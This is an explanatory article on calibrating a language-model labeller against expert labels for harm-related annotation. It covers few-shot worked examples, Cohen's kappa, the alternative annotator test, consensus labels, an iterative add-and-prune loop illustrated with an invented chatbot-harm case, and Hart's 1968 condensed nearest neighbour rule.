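# Calibrating a language-model labeller against human experts by feeding back and pruning examples

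## What it means to calibrate a language-model labeller

A language-model labeller is a large language model that follows a prompt to assign a category or a score to each item of a dataset. The items can be almost any text, such as chatbot replies or tutoring transcripts. Researchers use labellers when a dataset is too big for people to read. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on Chinese government policy in which three experts spent three months refining a codebook, the written definitions and rules for applying each label. Language models then applied the codebook to 3.3 million paragraphs.

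A labeller given only a general instruction will often label borderline items differently from the experts. Calibrating it means revising its prompt, without changing the model itself, until its labels match theirs. Most of the revision is adding worked examples, which are items shown in the prompt with their correct label and usually the reason for it.

Calibration also has an older meaning in machine learning, where a model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This differs from agreement with experts, since a labeller may match them on nearly every item and still give useless confidence figures. People who build labellers, which they tend to call "judges" or "annotators", commonly use "calibration" to mean the match with humans. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) assess the calibration of the judge in Anthropic's evaluation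 tool of that name by correlating its scores with their own on 40 transcripts. The best of eleven models reached a correlation of 0.86. A close match doesn't make the labels true, because a labeller that is well calibrated in this sense reproduces any mistake the experts share.

### How examples in a prompt change the output

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain labelling as a case of this. Ask the model to classify a student's goal as specific or vague, and it produces whichever word is the more probable continuation. In their account, the probability $p_i$ that token $i$ comes next is

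$$p_i=\frac{e^{w_i\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}}$$

Here $h$ is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the whole input, and $w_i$ is a list of weights for token $i$, fixed during training. Changing the prompt changes $h$, and with it the probability of one label relative to another, without changing any weights.

A few-shot prompt exploits this by putting a few solved cases before the item to label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set the usual terms. In few-shot use, the model receives some demonstrations of the task when it runs, and its weights don't change. In zero-shot use, it receives only an instruction. Fine-tuning updates the weights and typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues mostly used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in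 GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. A couple of hundred expert labels are therefore plenty for a prompt, though very few for fine-tuning.

Researchers only partly understand how the examples do their work inside the model; *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, still lists the mechanism as an open question. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, have one exact result. Take a block of a transformer, the standard architecture, in which an attention layer (which mixes in information from across the prompt) feeds a neural network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the new item when the prompt lacks the examples, and $a+\delta$ its output when the prompt has them. With the examples, the network's first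 step is to compute $W(a+\delta)$. It would compute the same thing without them if its weights were $W+\Delta W$, where

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

because then $\Delta W\,a = W\delta$. So the examples act like a small temporary edit to the weights, though no computer ever carries the edit out and the stored weights never change. The edit depends on $a$, hence on the item, which means that the same examples can push two items by different amounts. An example that leaves the attention output where it was contributes nothing.

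In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how each example in a prompt contributes. Working mainly with Gemma-2-2b, a small model, they isolated an internal signal that represents the task and found it close to a weighted sum of one part per example. When a prompt mixed ambiguous and clear examples, the model gave more attention to the clear ones. Their tasks, such as matching countries to capitals, were very different from judging harm. Still, it seems reasonable to guess that an example that fits several readings of a codebook does little to show which reading the experts hold.

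Examples can also make a labeller worse, so a team has to measure the effect of its own. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared prompts with and without examples in 75 settings, where the task was to predict how human annotators would disagree. The examples improved predictions on some datasets and worsened them on others. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), by contrast, the judges' labels came closer to the reference the more human annotations they had in the prompt. But in one condition those annotations included people's labels for the response being judged, so part of the gain is unsurprising.

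### The cycle, in an invented case

Suppose a team wants to know how often a consumer chatbot gives harmful advice. It has 100,000 of the chatbot's replies and wants a language model to label each one "harmful advice" or "not harmful". It sets aside 400 further replies for human experts to label. The team uses 200 of these as the calibration set, where it looks for disagreements between the model and the experts and picks worked examples for the prompt. The other 200 form the held-out set, which nobody uses to write, choose or prune any part of the prompt. Real projects split their items in other proportions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), for example, reports 540 hand-labelled items for tuning a judge's prompt and 108 held out.

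The work then runs as follows.

1. The experts label all 400 replies. Each works alone at first, and the group then settles on one label per reply by vote or discussion. That label is the expert consensus.
2. The model labels the 200 calibration items blind, with the codebook in its prompt and the experts' labels left out.
3. The team compares the two sets of labels and reads every disagreement.
4. Where the experts' label stands, the team adds the case to the prompt as a worked example.
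5. The model labels the calibration set again. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until agreement reaches a target that the team fixed in advance.
6. The team prunes the examples, removing those it can do without while agreement stays within a tolerance, also fixed in advance.
7. The model labels the held-out set with the final prompt, and the team reports the agreement it finds there.
8. The model labels the 100,000 replies, with periodic checks in case its agreement with the experts drifts.

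In one of the 200 calibration items, a user might write that their blood pressure has been normal for a month and ask whether they can stop taking their tablets. The chatbot congratulates them and agrees. On the first pass, the model labels the reply "not harmful". The experts had settled on "harmful advice", because the tablets may well be the reason for the normal readings and the reply never mentions a doctor. The worked example added to the prompt consists of the exchange, the experts' label and that explanation. The team hopes the model will then also correctly label a reply that approves of someone's plan to stop insulin. If only the label for the tablets case changes, the example has done little beyond correcting that one answer.

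Fang and colleagues point out that when the model and the expert disagree, the model has sometimes missed a nuance, but the human label may also be a slip, or the model may have returned a value outside the permitted range. In their running example, a model scored ten students' study goals for specificity, from 0 to 2. It matched the expert score on three and was one point too high on the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, was 0.222. The model's written reasons hinted at the cause. It had given one goal a 2 for being "specific, measurable, and actionable", when the score should have reflected specificity alone. Few-shot examples are one remedy they suggest for such a one-sided error, and after repeated revision of the prompt, alpha reached 0.894. They also warn that agreement on the items that guided the revisions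 will overstate how well the prompt works, which is the reason for step 7.

### From revising the policy to adding examples

*Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, August 2023) describes an early public version of this loop. Policy experts write a content policy, then pick a small number of examples and label them according to it to form a "golden set". GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy's definitions and clarify the text. They repeat the process until they are satisfied with the policy. For large volumes of data, a much smaller model can then be fine-tuned on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI said the process cut months of work to hours, and hoped it would spare human moderators some of the mental strain. It also cautioned that training may have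 left biases in the model's judgements and that people should keep checking the output.

That procedure changed the policy text from round to round, whereas the method described here mostly leaves the codebook alone and adds examples. A clarified rule covers every case it describes, and a human moderator can read it and object to it, while an example shows the right answer for one case and leaves the model to extend it. But experts can often give the right label and a reason long before they could write the rule. A study of tutoring transcripts by He and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Experts labelled disputed cases and explained why, and a model rewrote an early codebook accordingly. Models that applied the rewritten codebook reached 64.9% accuracy against expert labels, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that experts had revised by hand over six months. The end product was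 still a codebook, so the result supports collecting labelled cases with reasons more than it supports keeping them in the prompt.

Practitioners were doing the latter by 2024. Willison (2024) summarises Hamel Husain's "Critique Shadowing" method, in which a single domain expert marks each output yes or no and writes a critique detailed enough to use in a few-shot prompt. LangSmith, a product of the software company LangChain, automatically inserts human corrections into the evaluator's prompt as examples. In Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, developers take the majority label of three or more experts, add a few of the labelled samples to the prompt, and then test the judge against the experts. But University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that how people are brought into the loop determines whether the outcome is "a real quality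 signal or just expensive theater". Experts who label before they see any model output, as in step 1, at least avoid the most obvious kind of circularity, in which the model has already influenced the human labels.

### What the labels are for in AI safety

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, did something close to the invented case. To study whether chatbots keep to a requested style over long conversations, they needed to score 90,000 replies for harm, tone and human-likeness. Five people rated 36 calibration items and gave written reasons. For each new reply, the system fetched three of the 36 that matched it in persona, domain and stage of the conversation, and put them in the judge's prompt with all five ratings. The researchers left out the consensus label because they regarded disagreement on such questions as information. On held-out items,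 the judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.88 for harm but only 0.54 for human-likeness, so the harm results deserve a good deal more trust. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses labels even closer to those in the invented case. GPT-5 marked replies from the companion app Replika as harmful or non-harmful, with few-shot examples from 100 hand-annotated samples.

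Other labels are used in benchmarks, training data and monitoring. The safety benchmark *DailySafe* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge, and the model matched manual safety judgements on 269 of 300 conversations. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a safety filter whose training data began as 1.9 million samples. A language model relabelled them, and experts checked the cases where its repeated votes unanimously overruled the original label. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it uses AI judges to search user conversations for breaches of its Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (2026), a judge's ratings of worrying chatbot behaviour correlated at 0.49 with those of individual clinicians. The clinicians' ratings correlated at only 0.41 with one another, which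 limits how closely any labeller could match them.

A labeller's errors carry over into the findings. Every harmful-response rate in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) is based on labels from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human labels on 186 of 200 responses (93%). In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labelled a response safe that people marked unsafe. The paper concludes that its rates are mild underestimates, but the gap may be larger than that. Of the 100 sampled responses that GPT-4o-mini labelled safe, 13 were unsafe. If the same share held in a run where it labelled 95% of responses safe, a measured harm rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 17%.

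## The human reference and how agreement is measured

In the invented case, three experts label the 400 chatbot replies, and the team has to turn three opinions on each reply into one.

### Making a consensus

Testing the codebook on people before the main labelling helps because the disagreements that remain then have more to do with the items than with vague rules. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, did this for ANT-A, a benchmark of seven labelling tasks, such as sorting payment records into spending categories, with guidelines adapted from commercial use. For each task, ten professional annotators labelled about 50 pilot items. The researchers collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines to match. Five of the ten then labelled each of 1,500 items without seeing one another's labels.

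The experts in the invented case likewise label before they see anyone else's answer, the model's included, since an expert who knows that the model called a borderline reply harmless may simply go along with it. (A team may later want to reopen a label because the model's answer exposed a slip, which carries risks of its own.)

With three experts and two possible labels, a vote always produces a majority. Voting takes little effort and keeps the experts from swaying each other, but two experts who overlooked a dangerous drug interaction will outvote the one who noticed it. Discussion can correct this mistake, but the group may simply follow its most senior member. A reasonable compromise is to accept the unanimous labels and discuss only the split ones. Whichever method it chooses, the team should keep the labels the experts gave before any discussion. Only those labels can be used to measure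 how well the experts agree, since a successful discussion always ends in agreement.

Experts will still disagree on some items. Suppose the chatbot recommends a two-day fast. One expert thinks this is harmful because the user may be a teenager, another thinks it is fine for a healthy adult, and the conversation doesn't give the user's age. The team should record the split and the reasons on both sides. It should also keep the item out of the worked examples, because an example presents its label as the right answer. Dropping such items from the results without saying so would make the labeller look better than it is, so the team should report agreement both with and without them.

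### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

After the first pass over the 200 calibration items, the team counts how the model's labels compare with the consensus.

| | Model: harmful | Model: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: harmful | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Experts: not harmful | 14 | 146 | 160 |
| Total | 42 | 158 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match, here (28 + 146)/200, or 87%. Some of that would happen by luck. Imagine that the model ignored the replies and handed out its labels at random, still calling 21% of them harmful, while the experts call 20% harmful. Both would choose "harmful" on 0.20 × 0.21 = 4.2% of items and "not harmful" on 0.80 × 0.79 = 63.2%, so they would agree on 67.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

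$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.87-0.674}{1-0.674}\approx 0.60$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. The model's kappa is about 0.6, meaning that its improvement over chance agreement is about 60% of the maximum possible.

Raw agreement is most misleading when the category of interest is rare, as harmful behaviour usually is. If the experts call 2% of replies harmful, a labeller that marks every reply "not harmful" agrees with them 98% of the time, even though it finds none of the harmful replies and its kappa is 0.

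The rarity of harmful replies also changes the agreement figures, even when the labeller's behaviour stays the same. The model in the table catches 70% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags about 9% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on a dataset where the experts would call 5% of replies harmful, raw agreement would rise from 87% to 90%, while kappa would fall from 0.60 to 0.37. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, because the experts would consider only 30% of the flagged replies harmful, compared with two-thirds in the calibration set. The model's labels would also give a harm rate of 12%, against the experts' 5%. In the calibration set, the 12 misses and 14 false alarms nearly cancelled out, giving 21% against the experts' 20%, so the harm rate alone hid the errors. Comparing kappas across datasets with different mixes of labels is therefore risky, and it is better to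 publish the four counts as well.

The same thing happens between humans. ANT-A reports Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two labellers. These are four of its seven tasks:

| Task | Categories | Items on which at least four of five annotators agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing scenario classification | 31 | 86.1% | 0.84 |
| Image–text relevance | 3 | 89.9% | 0.56 |
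| Social text classification | 15 | 44.8% | 0.45 |
| Disease privacy assessment | 2 | 80.1% | 0.39 |

Annotators were near-unanimous slightly more often on image–text relevance than on billing, yet kappa is far lower for relevance because chance agreement is much more likely with three categories than with 31. The privacy task shows how a lenient measure can exaggerate agreement. An annotator's label matched at least one of the other four annotators' labels 93.9% of the time, but with two categories, a label fails to match only when all four others chose the opposite one.

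Kappa can also overstate how well a model agrees with humans, depending on whose labels it includes. Ke and colleagues scored each model by adding it to the five humans as a sixth annotator and computing kappa for the whole group. Six annotators make 15 pairs, and only five of them include the model, so the figure mostly measures how well the humans agree with one another. In the image classification task, a model with a plain prompt matched, for only 40.2% of the images, a label that at least two humans had chosen. The kappa for the group of six was still 0.76, against 0.81 for the humans alone. The same caution applies to the researchers' own system, which came within two points of human kappa on average. Comparing the model directly with the consensus, as in the invented case, keeps agreement among the humans from raising the model's score.

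### How well the experts agree with one another

Harmful advice has no verified correct labels, so the best available standard for judging a labeller's kappa is how well experts agree with each other when they apply the same codebook independently. A labeller that reaches a kappa of 0.60 with each expert is about as useful as another expert if the experts also reach only 0.60 with each other, but it falls well short if they reach 0.90.

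A consensus is more reliable than any single expert, so a model's agreement with the consensus shouldn't be compared directly with the experts' agreement with each other. Suppose that three experts each independently choose the right one of two labels 90% of the time. Any two of them will agree on 82% of items, but their majority will be right on 97%. A model exactly as accurate as one expert, making its own independent mistakes, would match the majority on 88%. Comparing that with the 82% would make the model look better than the experts, although it is only as accurate as each of them. Agreement between experts, often called the human ceiling, is therefore a ceiling only when the model is also compared with individual experts. Even then, a model may exceed it by making fewer random mistakes than the experts do.

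Llama 3.3 70B appeared to reach the ceiling as a labeller in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of what chatbots do when a user disputes an answer. Fourteen models each responded to 2,310 scripted challenges, and Llama labelled all 32,340 responses on four questions. To check its labels, one expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook. A second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's.

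The most difficult labels recorded whether the chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the labeller and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Alnasser and colleagues took this to suggest that much of the difficulty came from the fine distinctions between labels, which people also found hard.

Another result casts some doubt on that reading, because the labeller did poorly even on items clear enough for both experts to reach the same answer independently. The experts agreed on 69 of their 100 shared items, and the labeller matched the agreed label on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). On the other three questions, it matched the agreed label 84% to 96% of the time.

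The two kappas also come from different samples, one of 320 items and one of 100. On the 100 shared items, the second expert matched the first 69 times. The labeller matched the first expert at most 62 times, even assuming it did so on all 31 items where the experts disagreed. So the labeller did worse than the second expert on the items that allow a direct comparison, although the two kappas are almost equal.

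The disagreements were mostly about degree. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the labeller matched the experts' agreed label 85.2% of the time, and both kappas rose to 0.67. Its labels are therefore fairly good evidence of whether a chatbot kept or dropped its claim, but poor evidence of whether the chatbot softened it. A team calibrating this labeller would start with the 38 items on which it contradicted both experts, because the experts' uncertainty can't easily explain those.

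### The alternative annotator test

It is fairer to put the model and an expert through the same comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model or that expert better matches the remaining experts. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. With experts A, B and C, it works as follows.

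1. All three experts and the model label the items independently.
2. The team sets A aside. For each item, it works out what share of the remaining experts chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as A.
3. The model wins the item if its share is at least as high as A's. A wins if A's share is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts as a win for both.
4. The team computes the model's winning proportion, $\rho^f$, and A's, $\rho^h$. A statistical test then checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being so much cheaper.
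5. The team does the same with B set aside, then with C, and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it comes through the comparison with at least half of the experts, which here means two of the three.

If A, B and C all label the reply about blood pressure tablets harmful and the model doesn't, A's share is 1 and the model's is 0, so A wins the item. If B and C disagreed, either label would match exactly one of them, so A and the model would tie. With three experts and two labels, the model and the left-out expert can therefore score differently only on items where the other two experts agree.

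Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the humans are trusted experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. At 0.2, a model that wins 75% of items can pass against an expert who wins 90%, given enough items. Passing therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, which may be a lower standard than a safety team needs. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05, so a team that picks $\varepsilon$ after seeing the results could choose a value that gives the verdict it wants.

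They ran the test on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions, with six models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. The results often differed from what raw accuracy would suggest. When GPT-4o assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people, it matched the experts' majority on only 63% of items but passed the comparison with three of the four experts. On MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot conversations, it matched the majority on 68% of items but passed the comparison with none of the three experts. One reason may be that MT-Bench had only about two expert labels per item, so setting one expert aside usually left a single person to compare with.

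Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes enabled a model to pass. On SummEval, where experts rate summaries, no model passed with instructions alone. In a later run on samples of 100 items, two models passed on average after the researchers added four randomly chosen examples with majority labels.

SummEval also showed that a labeller can do well on the test by giving the common answer, which is the rare-category problem again. One of the dataset's four ratings is for consistency with the source text, and the experts gave it the top score 89% of the time. The only model to pass on that rating was Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave top scores to nearly everything. The other models gave the top score to about 30% of summaries. Across the whole dataset, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The paper offers a variant of the test that weights rare labels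 more heavily, and a team looking for rare harmful advice would need it.

The original test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is hard to arrange with busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, swaps one at random for the model's, and measures how much disagreement within the panel rises. The model passes if the rise is no more than 10%, with a margin for sampling error. The paper tests 18 models, most of them newer than those in the first study, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when each used whichever prompt suited it best. Results varied greatly by task. On the Loneliness dataset, human agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.90, and no panel that included a model exceeded 0.61.

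One of the 20 datasets, a set of images, came with known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But the test is unreliable when the humans barely agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when agreement is below 0.2.

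### Whether one label can stand for everyone

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, a labeller that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score. This is sensible if the minority is wrong. Critics of consensus labels object that on questions of harm the minority may have seen something real, which a majority vote discards.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) quantify this objection in *PLURIHARMS*. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Those who had met more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal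 participants tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% once the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%.

They also tested something very close to calibration with worked examples. GPT-4.1 predicted how each person would rate 50 requests whose ratings it hadn't seen. With no examples, its predictions were off by 26 points on average. The error was 25 points with 100 examples carrying the group's average ratings, and 20 points with 100 examples carrying that person's own ratings. The group's ratings therefore barely helped it predict individual ratings. Part of the gain from personal ratings may come from learning how someone uses the scale, since some people rarely go above 60 whatever they think. Even so, a labeller calibrated to an average shouldn't be described as predicting what people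 will find harmful.

Li and colleagues told participants to go by their own values and gave them no codebook, but a labeller often has the narrower job of applying a written policy. A policy might count a reply as harmful if it endorses stopping prescribed medicine without mentioning a doctor. An expert who privately believes that adults should decide such things for themselves can still apply that rule, and so can a model. People may well object to the policy, but then their disagreement is with whoever wrote it. Omar and colleagues similarly distinguish studies that need one target per item, which they consider the usual case, from studies of the disagreement itself. A company that must either block a reply or let it through needs a single label, as does a researcher who wants to report a single harm rate.

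This reply seems right but incomplete, because written rules don't settle every case. One payment record in ANT-A came from a "leisure tea house". The guidelines put drinks under food and dining, and leisure venues under culture and leisure. Even after the pilot and the clarified rules, three annotators chose food and two chose leisure. Ke and colleagues regard both answers as reasonable. A new rule would settle the category for tea houses, and it would hardly matter which one it chose. The choice of rule for the two-day fast would matter much more, because it would determine whether the labeller accounts for teenagers when it labels such advice.

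The make-up of the panel matters for the same reason. In a simulation with two groups of annotators with different views, Omar and colleagues found that a model following the larger group usually passed their test, while one following the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. Calderon and colleagues point out that in work on hate speech, the person who recognises an offensive post is often a lone annotator from an under-represented group. One remedy is to run the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group. Another is to show the model all the ratings instead of a consensus, as Reani and colleagues did. Both remedies require the experts' individual labels.

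## Turning disagreements into examples

On the first pass over the calibration set in the invented case, the model's labels differ from the experts' on 26 of the 200 replies. The model labels 12 replies fine that the experts consider harmful, and 14 harmful that they consider fine. The team reads all 26 cases before adding any to the prompt with the experts' labels, because some of those labels will be mistakes and others will be arguable.

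### Sorting the disagreements

Suppose the reading comes out like this.

| | Harm the model missed | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Expert slip | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unsettled | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 26 |

Only the 17 model errors are suitable as worked examples. The experts' slips need a corrected label instead. In one of them, the chatbot suggested 400 mg of ibuprofen for a headache, and two of the three experts misread the dose as 4,000 mg. When a correction is open to doubt, Fang and colleagues advise keeping both the old and new labels with a note of the reason, and they suggest using an adjudicator or a vote. The five unsettled replies, including the one about the two-day fast, stay out of the prompt.

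Bad labels are far more common among the disagreements than elsewhere. The four slips make up 2% of the calibration set but 15% of the 26 disagreements. Together, the slips and the unsettled replies account for 9 of the disagreements, so a team that skipped the sorting would present a wrong or doubtful label as the right answer in about a third of its examples.

Correcting the four slips raises agreement from 174 to 178 of the 200 replies, and kappa from 0.60 to 0.67, with no change to the prompt. Some of that gain is real, but the team rechecked only the labels that differed from the model's, so any slip that matched the model's label remains uncorrected.

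It is harder to tell a model error from an unclear case, because the experts who chose the labels tend to find those labels obvious. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two education graduate students apply the same codebooks as the model to 40 items from each of four educational datasets. Neither student had helped make the reference labels. If careful newcomers make errors about as often as the model does, the codebook or the task is probably at fault, and more examples may not help much.

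Xu and colleagues turn this into an estimate. If newcomers get a share $h$ of the items wrong in a certain way and the model gets a share $m$ wrong in the same way, they attribute $\frac{h}{h+m}\,m$ to the task and the rest to the model. By this measure, almost all the improvement from moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 or adding examples was in the model's own errors, and the errors that came from the task changed little. The formula produces much of this pattern by itself, which makes the result less impressive. With $h$ at 20%, if a model improves from 30% wrong to 20% wrong, the formula attributes 8 of those 10 percentage points to the model's own errors, whatever really changed. The newcomers' test is still worth running because it takes only two people and 40 items.

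For labels on an ordered scale, Xu and colleagues also distinguish answers that are one step off from those that are further off. They suggest adding examples near the boundary to address one-step errors and clarifying the codebook definition to address larger ones. When the task was to rate how far teachers build on what a student has said, newcomers' errors were mostly one step off, and optimising the prompt with 200 labelled examples improved accuracy substantially. On a task about tutors' teaching moves, where the errors were mostly larger, prompting of any kind barely helped.

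### The loop as an algorithm

The loop takes five inputs: the model, the codebook, the calibration set with its corrected labels, a target level of agreement, and a maximum number of rounds. The example set $S$ starts out empty, and $f(x;S)$ is the label the model gives to item $x$ when its prompt contains the codebook and $S$. Each round goes as follows.

1. The model gives every calibration item $x$ the label $f(x;\,S\setminus\{x\})$. In words, if an item is itself a worked example, the team hides that example while the model labels the item.
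2. The team computes agreement with the experts. It stops if agreement has reached the target, if two rounds have passed without improvement, or if it has used up its rounds. It keeps the example set that scored best, which may not be the latest.
3. Otherwise the team sorts the new disagreements, corrects any slips and sets aside the unsettled items.
4. It adds the model errors, or a selection of them, to $S$ and returns to step 1.

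Fang and colleagues recommend setting the target agreement before labelling starts, based on how the labels will be used. Comparing two groups of chatbots might need less agreement than deciding which single replies to block. Setting the target in advance also keeps a team from continuing to revise the prompt just because agreement is still rising. They also recommend logging the date, prompt version and agreement for each round.

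Hiding an item's own example in step 1 makes a surprisingly large difference. Imagine that the 17 examples teach the model nothing beyond their own answers. If they stay in the prompt while the model labels those same items, it can copy the answers, and agreement jumps from 178 to 195 of 200, or 97.5%. Leaving the 17 items out of the count gives nearly the same flattering result, 178 of 183, because the team has removed the hard cases from the test. With each item's own example hidden, agreement stays at 89%, as it should. (Even this figure is somewhat optimistic once the team has chosen examples by studying these items, so the final check uses the held-out set.)

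Step 4 can also make right answers wrong. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) measured this with nine models on five datasets of toxic language. Its rescue rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a new prompt corrects, and its corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that the prompt makes wrong. Prompts with a definition, examples or both corrected only 34.8% of all errors, and 20.8% of those the model had made with over 90% stated confidence.

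Newly introduced errors are easy to overlook when average accuracy rises. Adding each dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels, yet average accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 82.0%. With two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, so about 6.5% of the labels must have gone from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong. The definitions therefore corrected about 33% of the labels that had been wrong (the rescue rate) and spoiled about 6% of those that had been right (the corruption rate).

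If the same rates held in the invented case, the new prompt would fix about 7 of the 22 remaining disagreements and break about 11 of the 178 agreements. The change helped Casanova and colleagues' models, but it would make this labeller slightly worse because more of its labels are already right. A team that reread only the disagreements would miss the new errors.

Repeated correction didn't help much in their experiments either. They tried correcting models over three turns, adding examples, the definition and finally a request to reconsider. The rescue rate was 7.5% after the first turn and only 18.7% after the third. All nine models were over a year old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may follow examples more readily. But a team can't assume that enough rounds will bring the model to the target, so the loop needs the other two reasons to stop.

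### A precedent from 1968

The idea of learning only from mistakes is much older than language models. The nearest-neighbour rule, a simple classifier, stores labelled items and gives each new item the label of the closest stored item. Storing everything takes space, so in 1968 Peter Hart proposed the condensed nearest neighbour rule, which stores only the items the classifier gets wrong. *An upper bound on prototype set size for condensed nearest neighbor* (2013) defines the procedure formally. It starts with an empty store, goes through the training items in any order, and adds each item that the current store mislabels. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing. The store is then consistent, meaning it labels every training item correctly.

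For example, suppose six replies lie on a line at positions 1 to 6, and the first three are harmless and the last three harmful. Working from left to right, the procedure stores 1 because an empty store can't label anything. It labels 2 and 3 correctly, mislabels 4 and stores it, then labels 5 and 6 correctly. On the second pass, 3 is closer to 4 than to 1, so the procedure mislabels it as harmful and stores it. The third pass finds no errors, leaving three replies in the store. If the procedure had started with 3 and then 4, it would have needed only those two.

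So even with this simple rule, a new item can break an answer that used to be right. The final store also depends on the order of the items, which *Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (2020) lists among the method's drawbacks. Finding the smallest consistent store is NP-hard, as *Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Condensing* (2023) notes, so no known method does it quickly for every dataset. (Pruning a prompt runs into a similar problem.)

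Hart's procedure still always finishes. A stored item is its own nearest neighbour, so the classifier can't get it wrong again unless an identical item has a different label. Each pass therefore either stores at least one new item or is the last, and there are only finitely many items to store.

This guarantee does not hold for a language model. In Hart's rule, a new item changes the answers only for items that lie closer to it than to anything else in the store. The result of Dherin and colleagues implies that a new example in a prompt can change the answer on any item, by an amount that depends on the item. An example about blood pressure tablets might correct a reply about insulin but spoil one about vitamins, and the example added to fix the vitamins reply might spoil a third. The loop would still end after 200 additions, when the calibration set ran out, but the model might still disagree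 with the experts on some items.

The order of the examples in the prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) gave Llama 3 8B twenty examples of offensive and inoffensive tweets. With all the inoffensive examples first, the model had a macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight, of 0.69. When they shuffled the examples, it fell to 0.55. A team could easily blame such a drop on the example it had just added when the cause was the new order.

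### Learn-from-Mistakes

*On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to Hart's procedure on language models. The task was to say whether a piece of code contains a security vulnerability. The paper's algorithm, Learn-from-Mistakes, asks the model about each item in a labelled training set and adds the items the model gets wrong to a pool. After the last item, it draws examples at random from the pool, 20 in the main experiments, and uses them in the prompt for all test items.

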